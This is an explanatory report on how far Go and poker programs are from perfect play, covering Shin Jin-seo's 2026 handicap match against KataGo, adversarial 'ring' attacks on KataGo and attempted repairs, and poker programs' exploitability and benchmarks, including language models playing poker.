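Weak players' scores swing by dozens of points in a game, so one stone often makes no difference. Between two nearly perfect players the margins would be tiny, and a stone would decide almost every game. If winning margins follow a bell curve, 230 Elo points per stone corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17 points on the board, and 367 Elo to about 11. This model is crude, since real margins have more extreme values than a bell curve, but it shows why the Elo value of a stone depends on how strong the players are.

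### Professionals who take stones from programs

In December 2019 Lee Sedol played three games against HanDol, a Korean program. Smith (2019) followed the match on a forum for chess programmers in *Human vs AI handicap go*. Lee won the first game with an extra stone, lost the second on even terms and lost the third, again with an extra stone. White also got komi, so the handicap was smaller than usual. If the extra stone meant two stones on the board and the komi was the standard 7.5 points, Lee started about 12 points ahead.

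His win is weak evidence of the size of the gap. HanDol lost that game by missing a short tactical sequence that Smith thinks few strong amateurs would have missed. It also wasn't the best program of its day, having come third in a world computer championship that August, which Tencent's FineArt won.

Professionals have played far more games against FineArt. Morse told Lantz that any professional can challenge it on the Fox server with two stones and that it wins about 90% of the time, slightly less against the very best players and more against the rest. These are casual games at about a minute a move, and the 90% is his impression, not a count. If it is accurate, an average professional with two stones is still 382 Elo points weaker than FineArt. At 367 points a stone, one more stone would make the games about even.

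Reports on KataGo suggest a gap at least that large. A forum thread, *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?*, links to eight videos in which a player named Yoonyoung loses every game to KataGo, mostly with a three-stone handicap. It also links to a win by the professional Choi Cheolhan with a two-stone handicap, but a single win is weak evidence because people are more likely to share a surprising win than another defeat. In 박's *인류 최강 신진서, '2점 접바둑'으로 '최강 AI' 이길까*, an official of the Korean Go association says that other professionals can't hold out against KataGo with three stones and sometimes lose with four.

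### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, played three games against KataGo in Seoul to mark ten years since Lee Sedol's match. He started with two stones. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes him as saying that humans can't beat AI on even terms but that three stones would give him the advantage. Shin also said he had never won a two-stone game against an AI before the organisers approached him. He put his chances below 10% if the middle game turned into a fight and at 60 to 70% or more if he could reach a quiet endgame.

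The conditions favoured Shin in other ways too. He had five hours a game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move, or at most 48 minutes in a game of 290 moves. It had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). It ran on four gaming graphics cards and could examine about 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

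| Date | Result | Moves | Points Shin lost from his 18.5-point start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 | about 47 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 | 290 | 14 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 | 221 | 7 |

In the first game, KataGo's second move was an odd approach to a corner from three spaces away. Shin thought the move cost KataGo about a point, but it made his month of preparation useless. The game began to turn sharply against him around move 70, and KataGo gained the upper hand in a battle along the lower side. At move 103 he tried to split two groups of white stones, and the estimated winning chances favoured KataGo for the first time. KataGo then captured five of his stones in a corner. When Shin resigned, the program estimated that he was 28.8 points behind.

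In the second game, Shin chose a long *joseki*, a standard sequence of moves in a corner, and played more than 50 moves of it without error. This settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin later cut a large white group in two and won the fight that followed, although his estimated winning chances dropped to 89% at one point, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*.

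In the quiet third game, Shin's estimated winning chances never fell below 95%, or 99% in some reports. He lost only 7 points over about 110 moves, or 0.06 points a move, compared with 0.1 in the second game. Morse told Lantz that people who beat FineArt with two stones usually win by half a point, or perhaps three and a half, and he called a margin of 11.5 points "absolutely absurd".

A loss of 7 points is about the size of komi. If Shin could keep his losses that low in every game, he would have an even chance against KataGo without any stones, by moving first and giving no komi. Morse mentions this calculation but doesn't believe it, and neither does Shin. In Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다*, Shin says that guarding a lead would hardly win an even game, where he would have no lead to guard. He would have to go back to his usual fighting style, which exposes him to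 the kind of loss he suffered in the first game.

The margins also look worse for Shin over all three games. He lost an average of about 23 points a game, more than his head start. Most of that average comes from one very large loss, and a player who is already losing has no reason to limit the margin, so the number of wins is the fairer measure.

### What three games can show

Suppose Shin's real chance against KataGo with two stones was 10% a game, like that of the professionals who challenge FineArt. He would then win at least two games out of three with probability

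3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8% of the time. So he probably does better than that. Two wins and a loss is about 14 times as likely for a player with a 50% chance per game as for one with a 10% chance. The organisers also announced the match in advance, so nobody picked it out afterwards for its surprising result.

Three games are too few to show much beyond that. The exact 95% confidence interval for Shin's win rate, based on two wins in three games, runs from about 9% to 99%. At 367 points a stone, the lower end means that Shin would need a third stone to break even. The upper end would make him the favourite without a handicap, which is implausible. After the match, he told reporters that he couldn't say with confidence that he would beat KataGo consistently with two stones, and The Korea Times reported that he was cautious about whether a rematch should use a different handicap.

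The interval is also calculated as if Shin had the same chance of winning every game. He changed his opening after the first loss and was visibly calmer, so he may have been learning how to play this opponent. He had also studied the program for months. The commentator Park Jung-sang, a 9-dan professional, thinks without ten years of training with AI, even three stones would have been difficult for a human.

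### Was KataGo at full strength?

A program that trains only on even games has little practice at coming from behind. KataGo's creator, David Wu, described its remedy in *KataGo new run*, writing on a forum as lightvector. In some of its training games, one side gets many more *playouts* (simulated lines of play) per move than the other but starts at a disadvantage. The neural network's input includes which side it is playing. Wu reports that it learns to play aggressively with more playouts and solidly with fewer. In a handicap game, the operator can set KataGo to play like the side with more playouts.

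Morse told Lantz that these features "were tuned down a little bit" for the match. His evidence is mixed. At the time, KataGo's odd move in the first game convinced him that the handicap mode was on, and he later called the move extremely unlikely without it. But he also says that the sponsors plan to make KataGo stronger for next year's match, perhaps by switching on the handicap mode and letting it calculate on Shin's time. Shin said that KataGo didn't take desperate risks even when it was behind, which fits a program without the handicap mode.

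If Morse is right, KataGo was like Stockfish playing without its queen. Stockfish plays far worse at such odds than Leela's specialised bots. A Go program built to beat humans from behind might likewise be able to give Shin three stones. This is a guess based on chess, because nobody has measured how much KataGo's existing handicap mode helps against professionals. The improvement may be smaller in Go, since KataGo can already maximise its score when every move loses.

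Playing for mistakes also requires predicting well which mistakes the opponent will make. Morse thinks this is why the long joseki in the second game went wrong for KataGo. Such a complicated sequence would be a good trap against a copy of KataGo with fewer playouts, but Shin had memorised it.

The match therefore shows roughly what KataGo could do with 20 seconds a move on ordinary hardware, and the best program might be able to give Shin more than two stones. According to Morse, Shin won without using the blind spots that have let much weaker players beat KataGo.

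### How far above the engines is perfect play?

Before programs were strong, professionals liked to guess how many stones they would need against God, a player who never makes a mistake. Three was a common answer, and some said four. Even though KataGo isn't perfect, most professionals lose to it with three stones and some lose with four, so the old guess was probably too low for them.

Morse thinks KataGo is within one stone of perfect play, and he would be surprised if a perfect player gained more than komi against it over a game. He points out that errors of perhaps a tenth of a point decide the games KataGo plays against itself, and that the top programs can barely beat each other in tournaments.

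Close games between programs aren't enough to show that they are near perfect play. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol would also have played close games against itself, and a year later DeepMind had a version that could give it a three-stone handicap. If KataGo misjudges some kind of position, both players make the same error when it plays itself, so the error doesn't show in the score. Human experts can't check its judgment well either, though Morse says that Shin sometimes disagrees with a KataGo recommendation and believes he has found a mistake.

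Exact solutions would be a better test, but they exist only for small parts of the game. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tested the program on endgame puzzles made of separate regions, for which a solver can compute the best moves and the exact score. Stronger networks chose better moves, but KataGo still had trouble competing with the solver. These puzzles don't show how many points KataGo loses in the opening, where there is no solver to compare it with.

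The number of stones an Elo gain is worth also varies. The gap of about 1,100 Elo points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master was worth three stones. In the bell-curve model, a 100-point Elo gain by a new version of KataGo is worth about 4 points on the board if margins vary by 11 points, as they seem to have done for AlphaGo, but only about 1 point if they vary by 3. As programs approach perfect play and their margins narrow, their ratings can keep rising while the gains on the board become very small. KataGo's developers still expect it to improve. Its latest major release supports transformers, a newer type of neural network that they call generally much stronger for the same amount of computation.

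For the same reason, a perfect player could be far above KataGo in Elo while being only one stone better. If the perfect player won even games by 14 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, it would win 99.7% of them, which corresponds to a gap of about 1,000 Elo points. It would still usually lose if KataGo had two handicap stones.

If Shin is about even with KataGo at two stones, and KataGo is at most 14 points from perfect play, then Shin is at most about 33 points from perfect play, or roughly three handicap stones. This is surprisingly close to the old guess. But the estimate depends on three games, Morse's judgement, and the assumption that point gaps can be added across opponents, which DeepMind's caveat gives reason to doubt. A perfect player who knew Shin's habits could probably give him a larger handicap.

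## How weaker opponents beat superhuman Go programs

The estimate that KataGo plays within one stone of perfect play comes from games in which both sides try to play good Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo far stronger than any human, even though a novice can beat the program.

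### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

KataGo learned Go by playing against copies of itself. The attacker trained against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. It learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it ran KataGo's neural network to predict the replies, much as Leela's odds bots allow for the mistakes a human is likely to make. It could run the network on any position but could not see the numbers inside it, and it had to follow the rules of Go.

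The first attack exploited the way a game ends. Play stops when both sides pass in a row. Human players then agree on which stones are doomed and remove them, but the computer rules KataGo trained under mostly count whatever is still on the board. KataGo, playing without any search, passed while the attacker's doomed stones still stood in its territory. The attacker then passed too and won on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games this way, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

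Repeating the training against the patched program produced a much more serious attack, which also works on the unpatched one. In the table, *visits* are roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before a move. The attacker always used 600 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
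| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The figures from 50 games are uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way. Still, 10 million visits is nearly 400 times as many as KataGo could make per move against Shin Jin-seo, and takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

A score of 97.3% puts the attacker 623 Elo points above KataGo. But one of the paper's authors, a Go novice, beat the attacker by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The attacker also played over 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

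People can also use the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on KGS at the time, a version of KataGo run by somebody else. He also won when he gave it three, five and nine handicap stones. He beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, even when each used 100,000 visits a move. Other players have since beaten FineArt the same way.

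### How the trap works

A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker starts by placing a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a closed ring, and the attacker slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. Capturing the small group would give the ring room to survive, but KataGo plays elsewhere and eventually loses the ring and the game.

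In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The attacker set up the inner group at move 20 and began surrounding the ring at move 74. KataGo could still have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found. KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and drops sharply shortly before the capture, often only one move before.

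The shape of the group causes the mistake. Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and broke it by changing the colour or place of one or two stones. This barely changed the score, which stones were safe or the best next move, but many versions of KataGo then evaluated the position completely differently. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network classifies groups as safe or unsafe by a local rule that fails for large groups. Rings are also very rare in normal games, so a program that plays only against itself gets little practice with them.

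More search helps, because KataGo then looks far enough ahead to find the capture. But an attacker that trains against deeper search learns to set traps that take more moves to complete. In games the attacker won, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape when KataGo searched little, and 8.4 moves after that point when it used 10 million visits. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in five of the positions where it had gone wrong, and it chose a losing move in all five.

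### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of games started from positions with rings. Within months the original attacker was losing almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a variation on the same trap.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each against attackers newly trained to beat it. The first was Wu's method, which he had by then extended with positions from later attacks. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the attacker. The third was a new Go program that used a transformer and was trained from scratch, in case the weakness came from the older kind of network, which processes the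 board in small patches.

| Defended program | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer program | – | 78% | 467% |

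The win rates against KataGo show that a year and a half of Wu's training had not removed the weakness. Their rise doesn't show that the training made the weakness worse, because a different attacker played each version. The 467% is so high because the transformer program had trained for only a short time and the attacker's figure includes all the training of the original attacker it started from. The attacker's extra training took less computing power than the program's own training.

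All the attackers in the table use rings. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack that beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a place where it could normally take one back. But Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier position, and the attacker arranges the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. A group of the attacker's stones that would otherwise have been captured then survives. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a post about the same research, illustrates it move by move.

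The defences partly worked. Each round of the arms race produced a network that beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time. An attacker trained separately against the final network won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The newer versions are also harder for people to beat. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, Pelrine beat the December 2023 network by hand when it played without search, but his method is difficult to learn and requires more precision the more the program searches.

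Defending against a known attack takes little computing power, but KataGo doesn't generalise from one ring to the next, even though the variations look almost the same to a human. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, but in their arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that searches for situations in which a trained player fails, without training an opponent. If it worked for Go, it could greatly reduce the computing power needed to find attacks.

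It's unclear how vulnerable today's KataGo is. It now supports transformers, but Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect that this alone fixes the problem. They suspect the training method, because a program that only plays against itself never faces an opponent that plays differently. They mention one network, part transformer and part older design, that was less vulnerable to a set of ring positions but not immune.

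### Strength that goes round in a circle

KataGo beats an amateur, the amateur beats the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Strength that loops like this, as in rock-paper-scissors, is called *non-transitive*. Ratings from a tournament between the attacker and several versions of KataGo would make the attacker look like the best Go player in history.

The spinning-top hypothesis of Czarnecki and colleagues seems to rule out weaker opponents beating superhuman Go programs. It holds that loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, narrow as skill rises. They think games have this shape because of what people enjoy. Players want practice to make them better and want different styles that beat each other, but they expect style to matter less as they improve.

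The proof that Go contains an enormous loop uses contrived players. Each one spends the opening placing stones on its own half of the board in a pattern that encodes its identity. It then reads the opponent's pattern, looks up the pair in a table, and plays to win or lose as the table specifies. The table can contain any loop. No sensible player would do this, so the proof doesn't show whether loops exist among strong players.

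*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) predicted that loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, would be most common at middle skill levels. To test this, it generated about 1,000 players per game by varying how far simple search programs looked ahead, and added some that tried to lose. It then computed the equilibrium mixture of these players, and the players in the mixture formed the top group. It removed that group and repeated the process until no players were left. A large group means many players who beat each other in loops. The largest groups were in the middle, as predicted. *JiangJun* (2023) later found the same pattern in Chinese chess.

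Wang and colleagues argue that their attack contradicts this hypothesis, because KataGo is far above the level where loops should have become rare. Their argument holds against the simplest version, in which games divide into layers and everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. Players in a loop must then share a layer, so a single layer would stretch from beginners to superhuman programs. It would contain KataGo, the novice, the attacker and every professional who loses to KataGo but would beat the attacker.

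Czarnecki and colleagues concede that real games don't divide so neatly, which is why they compared whole equilibrium groups. A player in a higher group can still lose to one in a lower group. The attack is harder to reconcile with their experiments, but those were very unlikely to find anything like it. Their Go experiments used a 3×3 board, and the ring attack only wins on boards of 12×12 or larger. Their sample of ordinary search programs also wouldn't have included an opponent trained for the equivalent of 2,200 days on one graphics processor to beat one particular player.

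The hypothesis may still describe players who are trying to play well. Loops among strong programs are probably rare in normal competition, and ratings work reasonably well there. But anyone who sets out to build a loop through a strong program can do so, at least in Go. The hypothesis could also hold at the very top, since a perfect player would never fall for the trap, but then KataGo is much further from the top than its rating suggests.

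### Three distances from perfect play

One can measure how far KataGo is from perfect play by its rating against other programs, the handicap it can give humans, or how badly it does against its most difficult opponent. The attacks show that these measures can give very different results.

Ratings from games between similar programs are the easiest to get but the least useful for finding rare mistakes. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 512 visits plays more than 600 Elo points above the best human, but that figure assumes strength is transitive. Games between two versions of KataGo don't expose a weakness that both share, so the newer version can gain hundreds of points without ever encountering a ring-shaped group of stones.

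Handicap games test programs against people, who play differently from programs, but the results depend on which people play and what they are trying to do. Shin was roughly even with KataGo at two stones while playing normal Go. Pelrine won while giving the KGS program nine stones, which are worth about 100 to 115 points if each stone after the second adds 12 to 14. The program must have lost more than 100 points through mistakes in that game. The estimate that KataGo is at most 14 points from perfect play can therefore hold only for ordinary games.

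Exploitability measures a program's worst-case loss. In poker, this can be stated as money lost per hand, but in Go it is close to all or nothing. Go has no luck, so an opponent who finds one way to beat a program that always answers the same way can repeat those moves and win every time. In principle, nearly every imperfect program therefore has the maximum worst-case loss, which makes exploitability useless for comparing them.

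Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring a program's robustness by the least computing power anyone needs to train an opponent that beats it a given share of the time, without using more computing power per move than the program does. For a win rate of 50%, this can't be more than the computing power used to train the program, because a copy would win half the games. By this measure, the robustness of the May 2024 KataGo at 65,536 visits is at most 9% of the computing power used to train it. The true figure could be much lower, since there may be an undiscovered attack that takes less computing power.

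They also propose a standard that doesn't require perfect play. A program meets it if a person of ordinary skill could never take over during a game and reliably do better. None of the programs they tested passes, because even an amateur can defend against these traps almost every time.

A program can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another. After nine rounds against attackers, the hardened KataGo was harder to beat at high search than the network it started from. But in ordinary games at 4,096 visits each, it lost 66% of its games to that network, a drop of about 115 Elo points.

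## How much a superhuman poker program can win

Researchers have computed exploitability exactly, in money per hand, for one version of poker, though the measure isn't useful for comparing Go programs.

That version is a form of Texas hold'em, the game in all the matches below. Each player gets two private cards, and up to five face-up cards are shared. In each of four betting rounds, players can fold (give up the pot), call (match a bet) or raise. Before play begins, two players must put in forced bets, called the small and big blinds. In a two-player game, a player who folds every hand loses at most 75 bb/100, because they put in half a big blind one hand and a whole one the next. Bet sizes are fixed in *limit* hold'em, while in *no-limit* a player can bet any amount up to all their chips.

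### Bluffing with three cards

Kuhn poker uses only a king, a queen and a jack, and an even simpler version shows how bluffing works. Ann and Bob each put one chip in the pot. Bob always has the queen, and Ann has the king or the jack, each half the time. Ann can check, and then the higher card wins the pot, or she can bet one more chip. If she bets, Bob can fold or call by adding one chip.

Ann should always bet with the king, which can't lose. The only question is how often to bluff with the jack. Her average winnings in chips per hand are:

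| Ann bluffs with the jack | Bob always folds | Bob calls two times in three | Bob always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| One time in three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

If Ann bluffs one time in three, she has the king in three out of four of her bets. Bob's call then risks one chip to win three and succeeds one time in four, so calling and folding give him the same result on average. This is Ann's equilibrium play, and it earns her an average of 1/3 of a chip per hand against any opponent. If she never bluffs, Bob can fold to every bet and reduce her average winnings to zero, so the exploitability of never bluffing is 1/3 of a chip per hand. Always bluffing is just as exploitable, because Bob can always call.

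At equilibrium, Bob calls two times in three. Ann then earns 1/3 of a chip on average, however often she bluffs. Bob never loses more than that on average, but he gains nothing extra when she bluffs too much or too little.

### Cepheus and limit hold'em

Two-player limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10^14 points where a player has to make a decision. In 2015 a group at the University of Alberta announced that its program Cepheus had essentially solved the game. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes how Cepheus found its strategy by playing against itself. For every action at every decision point, it kept a running total of how much more it would have won by always choosing that action. It then chose actions with positive totals more often. In the three-card game, if Bob folded too much, Ann's total for bluffing would rise and she would bluff more.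 Bob's total for calling would then rise, and so on until neither had much left to gain. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each.

A separate calculation then found the best possible counter-strategy. It would win 0.986 mbb per hand from Cepheus, or about 0.1 bb/100.

Bowling and colleagues call a game essentially solved if a lifetime of play couldn't reliably show that the solution is imperfect. They imagine somebody who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, which is about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. For the player to have a 95% chance of being ahead at the end, the edge would have to be at least

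1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand

or about 1 mbb. Cepheus is just under this, so even its worst possible opponent, playing without a single mistake, would have about a 1-in-20 chance of being behind after 70 years.

The solution also showed that the dealer, who acts last in every betting round except the first, wins between 8.77 and 8.97 bb/100 when both players use equilibrium strategies. The players take turns as dealer, so this advantage cancels out over a match.

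After the announcement, the group let visitors to its website play Cepheus. The players with the best results would include many who were lucky, so Bowling and colleagues used half of each player's hands to rank the players and the other half to measure their losses. Of the 821 players with at least 500 hands, the bottom fifth lost 22.5 bb/100 to Cepheus and the top fifth lost 8.7 bb/100. Professionals are often said to aim for 5 bb/100 against a weaker opponent.

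### How luck hides an edge

If a player wins an average of *e* big blinds per hand and the result of a single hand has standard deviation σ, the chance of being ahead after *n* hands is roughly

P(ahead) = Φ(e × √n / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. For the average lead to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for a 95% test, the player needs about (1.96 × σ / e)² hands.

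The standard deviation depends on the type of poker. In two-player no-limit hold'em it was about 24 big blinds in the matches of DeepStack, another University of Alberta program. That follows from the uncertainty in its raw results, which was ±22 bb/100 over 44,852 hands. For six-player no-limit, results from the program Pluribus imply about 7.5. For an edge of 5 bb/100, or 0.05 big blinds per hand, this gives:

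| Game | Standard deviation per hand | Ahead after 100 hands | Ahead after 10,000 hands | Hands needed for a 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player limit | 5 | 54% | 84% | 38,000 |
| Six-player no-limit | 7.5 | 53% | 75% | 86,000 |
| Two-player no-limit | 24 | 51% | 58% | 885,000 |

The figures for 100 hands are the roughest, because a few huge pots can decide such a short match and the total doesn't follow a bell curve. The hand counts in the last column are also optimistic, because the better player still fails the test half the time with that many hands. Passing it 95% of the time in two-player no-limit would take about three million hands.

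The professionals who faced Pluribus each played about 180 hands an hour across four tables. At that pace, one person would need nearly two and a half years of full-time work to play 885,000 hands. Researchers can't run matches that long, so they need a way to remove the luck from shorter ones.

### Removing the luck without bias

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes the method that most later studies use. It estimates how much a lucky or unlucky event was worth and subtracts that amount from the result.

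Suppose a player gets a good hand a quarter of the time and wins an average of 10 big blinds with it, but loses an average of 2 with all other hands. The player's edge is 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2 = 1 big blind per hand. Suppose also that an imperfect program estimates the good hand is worth +6 and the others −2. AIVAT subtracts these estimates from the results, so the good hand counts as 10 − 6 = 4 and the others as −2 + 2 = 0. The average is still 1 because the estimates average to zero across all hands, but the standard deviation falls from 5.2 to 1.7, so a test needs a ninth as many hands for the same precision.

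The estimate for the good hand was wrong by 4 big blinds, but this didn't bias the result. The probability of each card is known exactly, so the corrections average to zero whatever the estimates are. Bad estimates just remove less of the luck from the result. Players also can't improve their score by adapting their play to the method.

AIVAT corrects for the program's own random choices in the same way, because the program's probabilities of bluffing or calling are known. It also averages over all the private cards the program could have held, given how it played. It can't do this for human players, since nobody knows the probabilities behind their decisions. In DeepStack's matches, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85%, so reaching the same conclusion took 1/44 as many hands.

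Luck had a large effect on individual players' results. One of DeepStack's opponents won chips at 51.5 bb/100, but by the estimate of AIVAT, a method that reduces the effect of luck, DeepStack was the better player by 7.0 bb/100, give or take 11.9. DeepStack and its human opponents each won 14 of 28 tournaments that ended when one side ran out of chips. The AIVAT estimate of DeepStack's real chance of winning was 59%, give or take about two percentage points.

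### Matches against professionals

Four no-limit programs have played well-documented matches against professionals:

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Result, bb/100 | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | Four professionals | 80,000 | Lost by over 9 | Borderline significant |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | Won by 48.6 | ±4.0 |
| Libratus, 2017 | Four two-player specialists | 120,000 | Won by 14.7 | About ±8 |
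| Pluribus, 2019 | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | Won by 4.8 | ±4.9 |

DeepStack's win is by far the largest, but its size is due more to the opponents than to the program. According to *DeepStack* (2017), the International Federation of Poker helped recruit self-described professional players. They had four weeks to play 3,000 hands each, and only the top three won prizes, of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Eleven finished, and Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, reports that DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

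Seven of the 33 players lost more than 100 bb/100 after the correction for luck, though most of the seven played too few hands for a precise estimate. Even at the favourable end of the error range, three of them did worse than if they had folded every hand, which would lose 75 bb/100. Players with no hope of a prize had little reason to be careful, which may explain some of these losses. The result shows that DeepStack could beat these players easily, but not how it would have done against the best.

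Claudico and Libratus, both from Carnegie Mellon University, faced stronger opposition. Claudico lost by 9 bb/100 over 80,000 hands. Burch and colleagues note that professionals consider this margin huge, yet the loss was only on the edge of statistical significance. Communications of the ACM reports that the team then scrapped the program and started again. The new program, Libratus, played four specialists in January 2017, two of whom had also played Claudico.

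*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) reports that Libratus beat all four specialists individually and that the chance of such a result by luck was 0.0002. That probability implies the margin of about ±8 in the table. The specialists were each guaranteed $20,000 and divided another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips.

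Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many for the method behind Cepheus. Libratus therefore solved a simplified game that treated similar hands alike and allowed only certain bet sizes. In the later betting rounds, it computed a more detailed strategy for the current position. This strategy was designed so that the opponent would do no better with any hand than against the simplified strategy. At night, Libratus computed replies to the bet sizes its opponents had used most that day.

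In a small test game, a program that rounded unfamiliar bets to the nearest size it knew had an exploitability of 146.5 bb/100, and computing a new reply to each bet reduced this to 11.9. Nobody can calculate Libratus's exploitability in the full game, so its win over the specialists doesn't show how close it was to equilibrium play. Against Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program, Libratus won by only 6.3 bb/100, less than half its margin against the humans.

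Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus played six-player poker. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports that all 13 of its opponents had won at least $1 million playing professionally. Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, about what a strong professional earns, but it did so against professionals. With AIVAT, a method for reducing variance, 10,000 hands were as informative as about 90,000 would have been without it.

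The margin of error still includes a win rate of zero. The published test gives a 2.8% chance of doing this well by luck, but it is one-sided, testing only whether Pluribus was better than its opponents. The match also ran 13 hands longer than planned, and including the extra hands would have raised the win rate from 4.8 to 5.1 bb/100. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 3.3 bb/100, with a 1.4% chance of such a result by luck.

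Pluribus's edge is also harder to interpret than Libratus's. In a two-player game, equilibrium play guarantees at least breaking even over both seats. That guarantee does not hold with six players, because two opponents could work together, or a weak player could hand chips to a better one. The humans were told not to collude.

### Poker programs and language models in 2026

GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training tools, runs the main public benchmark. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's own program, GTO Wizard AI, beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 bb/100 over 150,000 hands in 2022. Slumbot had won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018. Part of the margin probably comes from Slumbot's known weakness of relying on a simplified game with limited bet sizes. The paper concludes that GTO Wizard AI is the strongest no-limit program,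 but GTO Wizard AI never played Libratus.

The benchmark lets other programs play GTO Wizard AI and uses AIVAT to score them. Provost and colleagues tested 14 language models over 5,000 hands each, without tools or training for the game. The best, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 16 ± 3 bb/100. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4, and GPT-4, the oldest model, lost 136.2. GPT-4o lost 64.9, about as much as a program that folded every hand it could. The folding program lost a little less than the theoretical 75 because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folded first.

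Some of the losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got the suits of its own hand wrong about 2% of the time, for example by mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 had three of a kind but thought it held a king and a queen that had made nothing with the shared cards. The models were also predictable. When an opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know when to fold.

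Two months later, *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reported much smaller losses. Against the same opponent, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 on its own and 5.7 with the PokerSkill system, with a standard error of 2.1 on the second figure. PokerSkill is ordinary software that reads the cards and the betting so far, looks up advice written by experienced players, and narrows the model's choice to a few sensible actions. It needs no poker training and doesn't calculate equilibrium strategies during play, although its advice draws on what the experts learned from programs that calculate such strategies.

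The rules alone lost 13.2 bb/100, the same as GPT-5.5 without the rules. Combining them more than halved the loss. Li and colleagues note that all their combined systems lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did, but concede that this comparison is indirect. The error margins also need some care, because Provost and colleagues give ±8.6 bb/100 for Claude Opus 4.6 without help, while Li and colleagues give ±4.4 for the same result.

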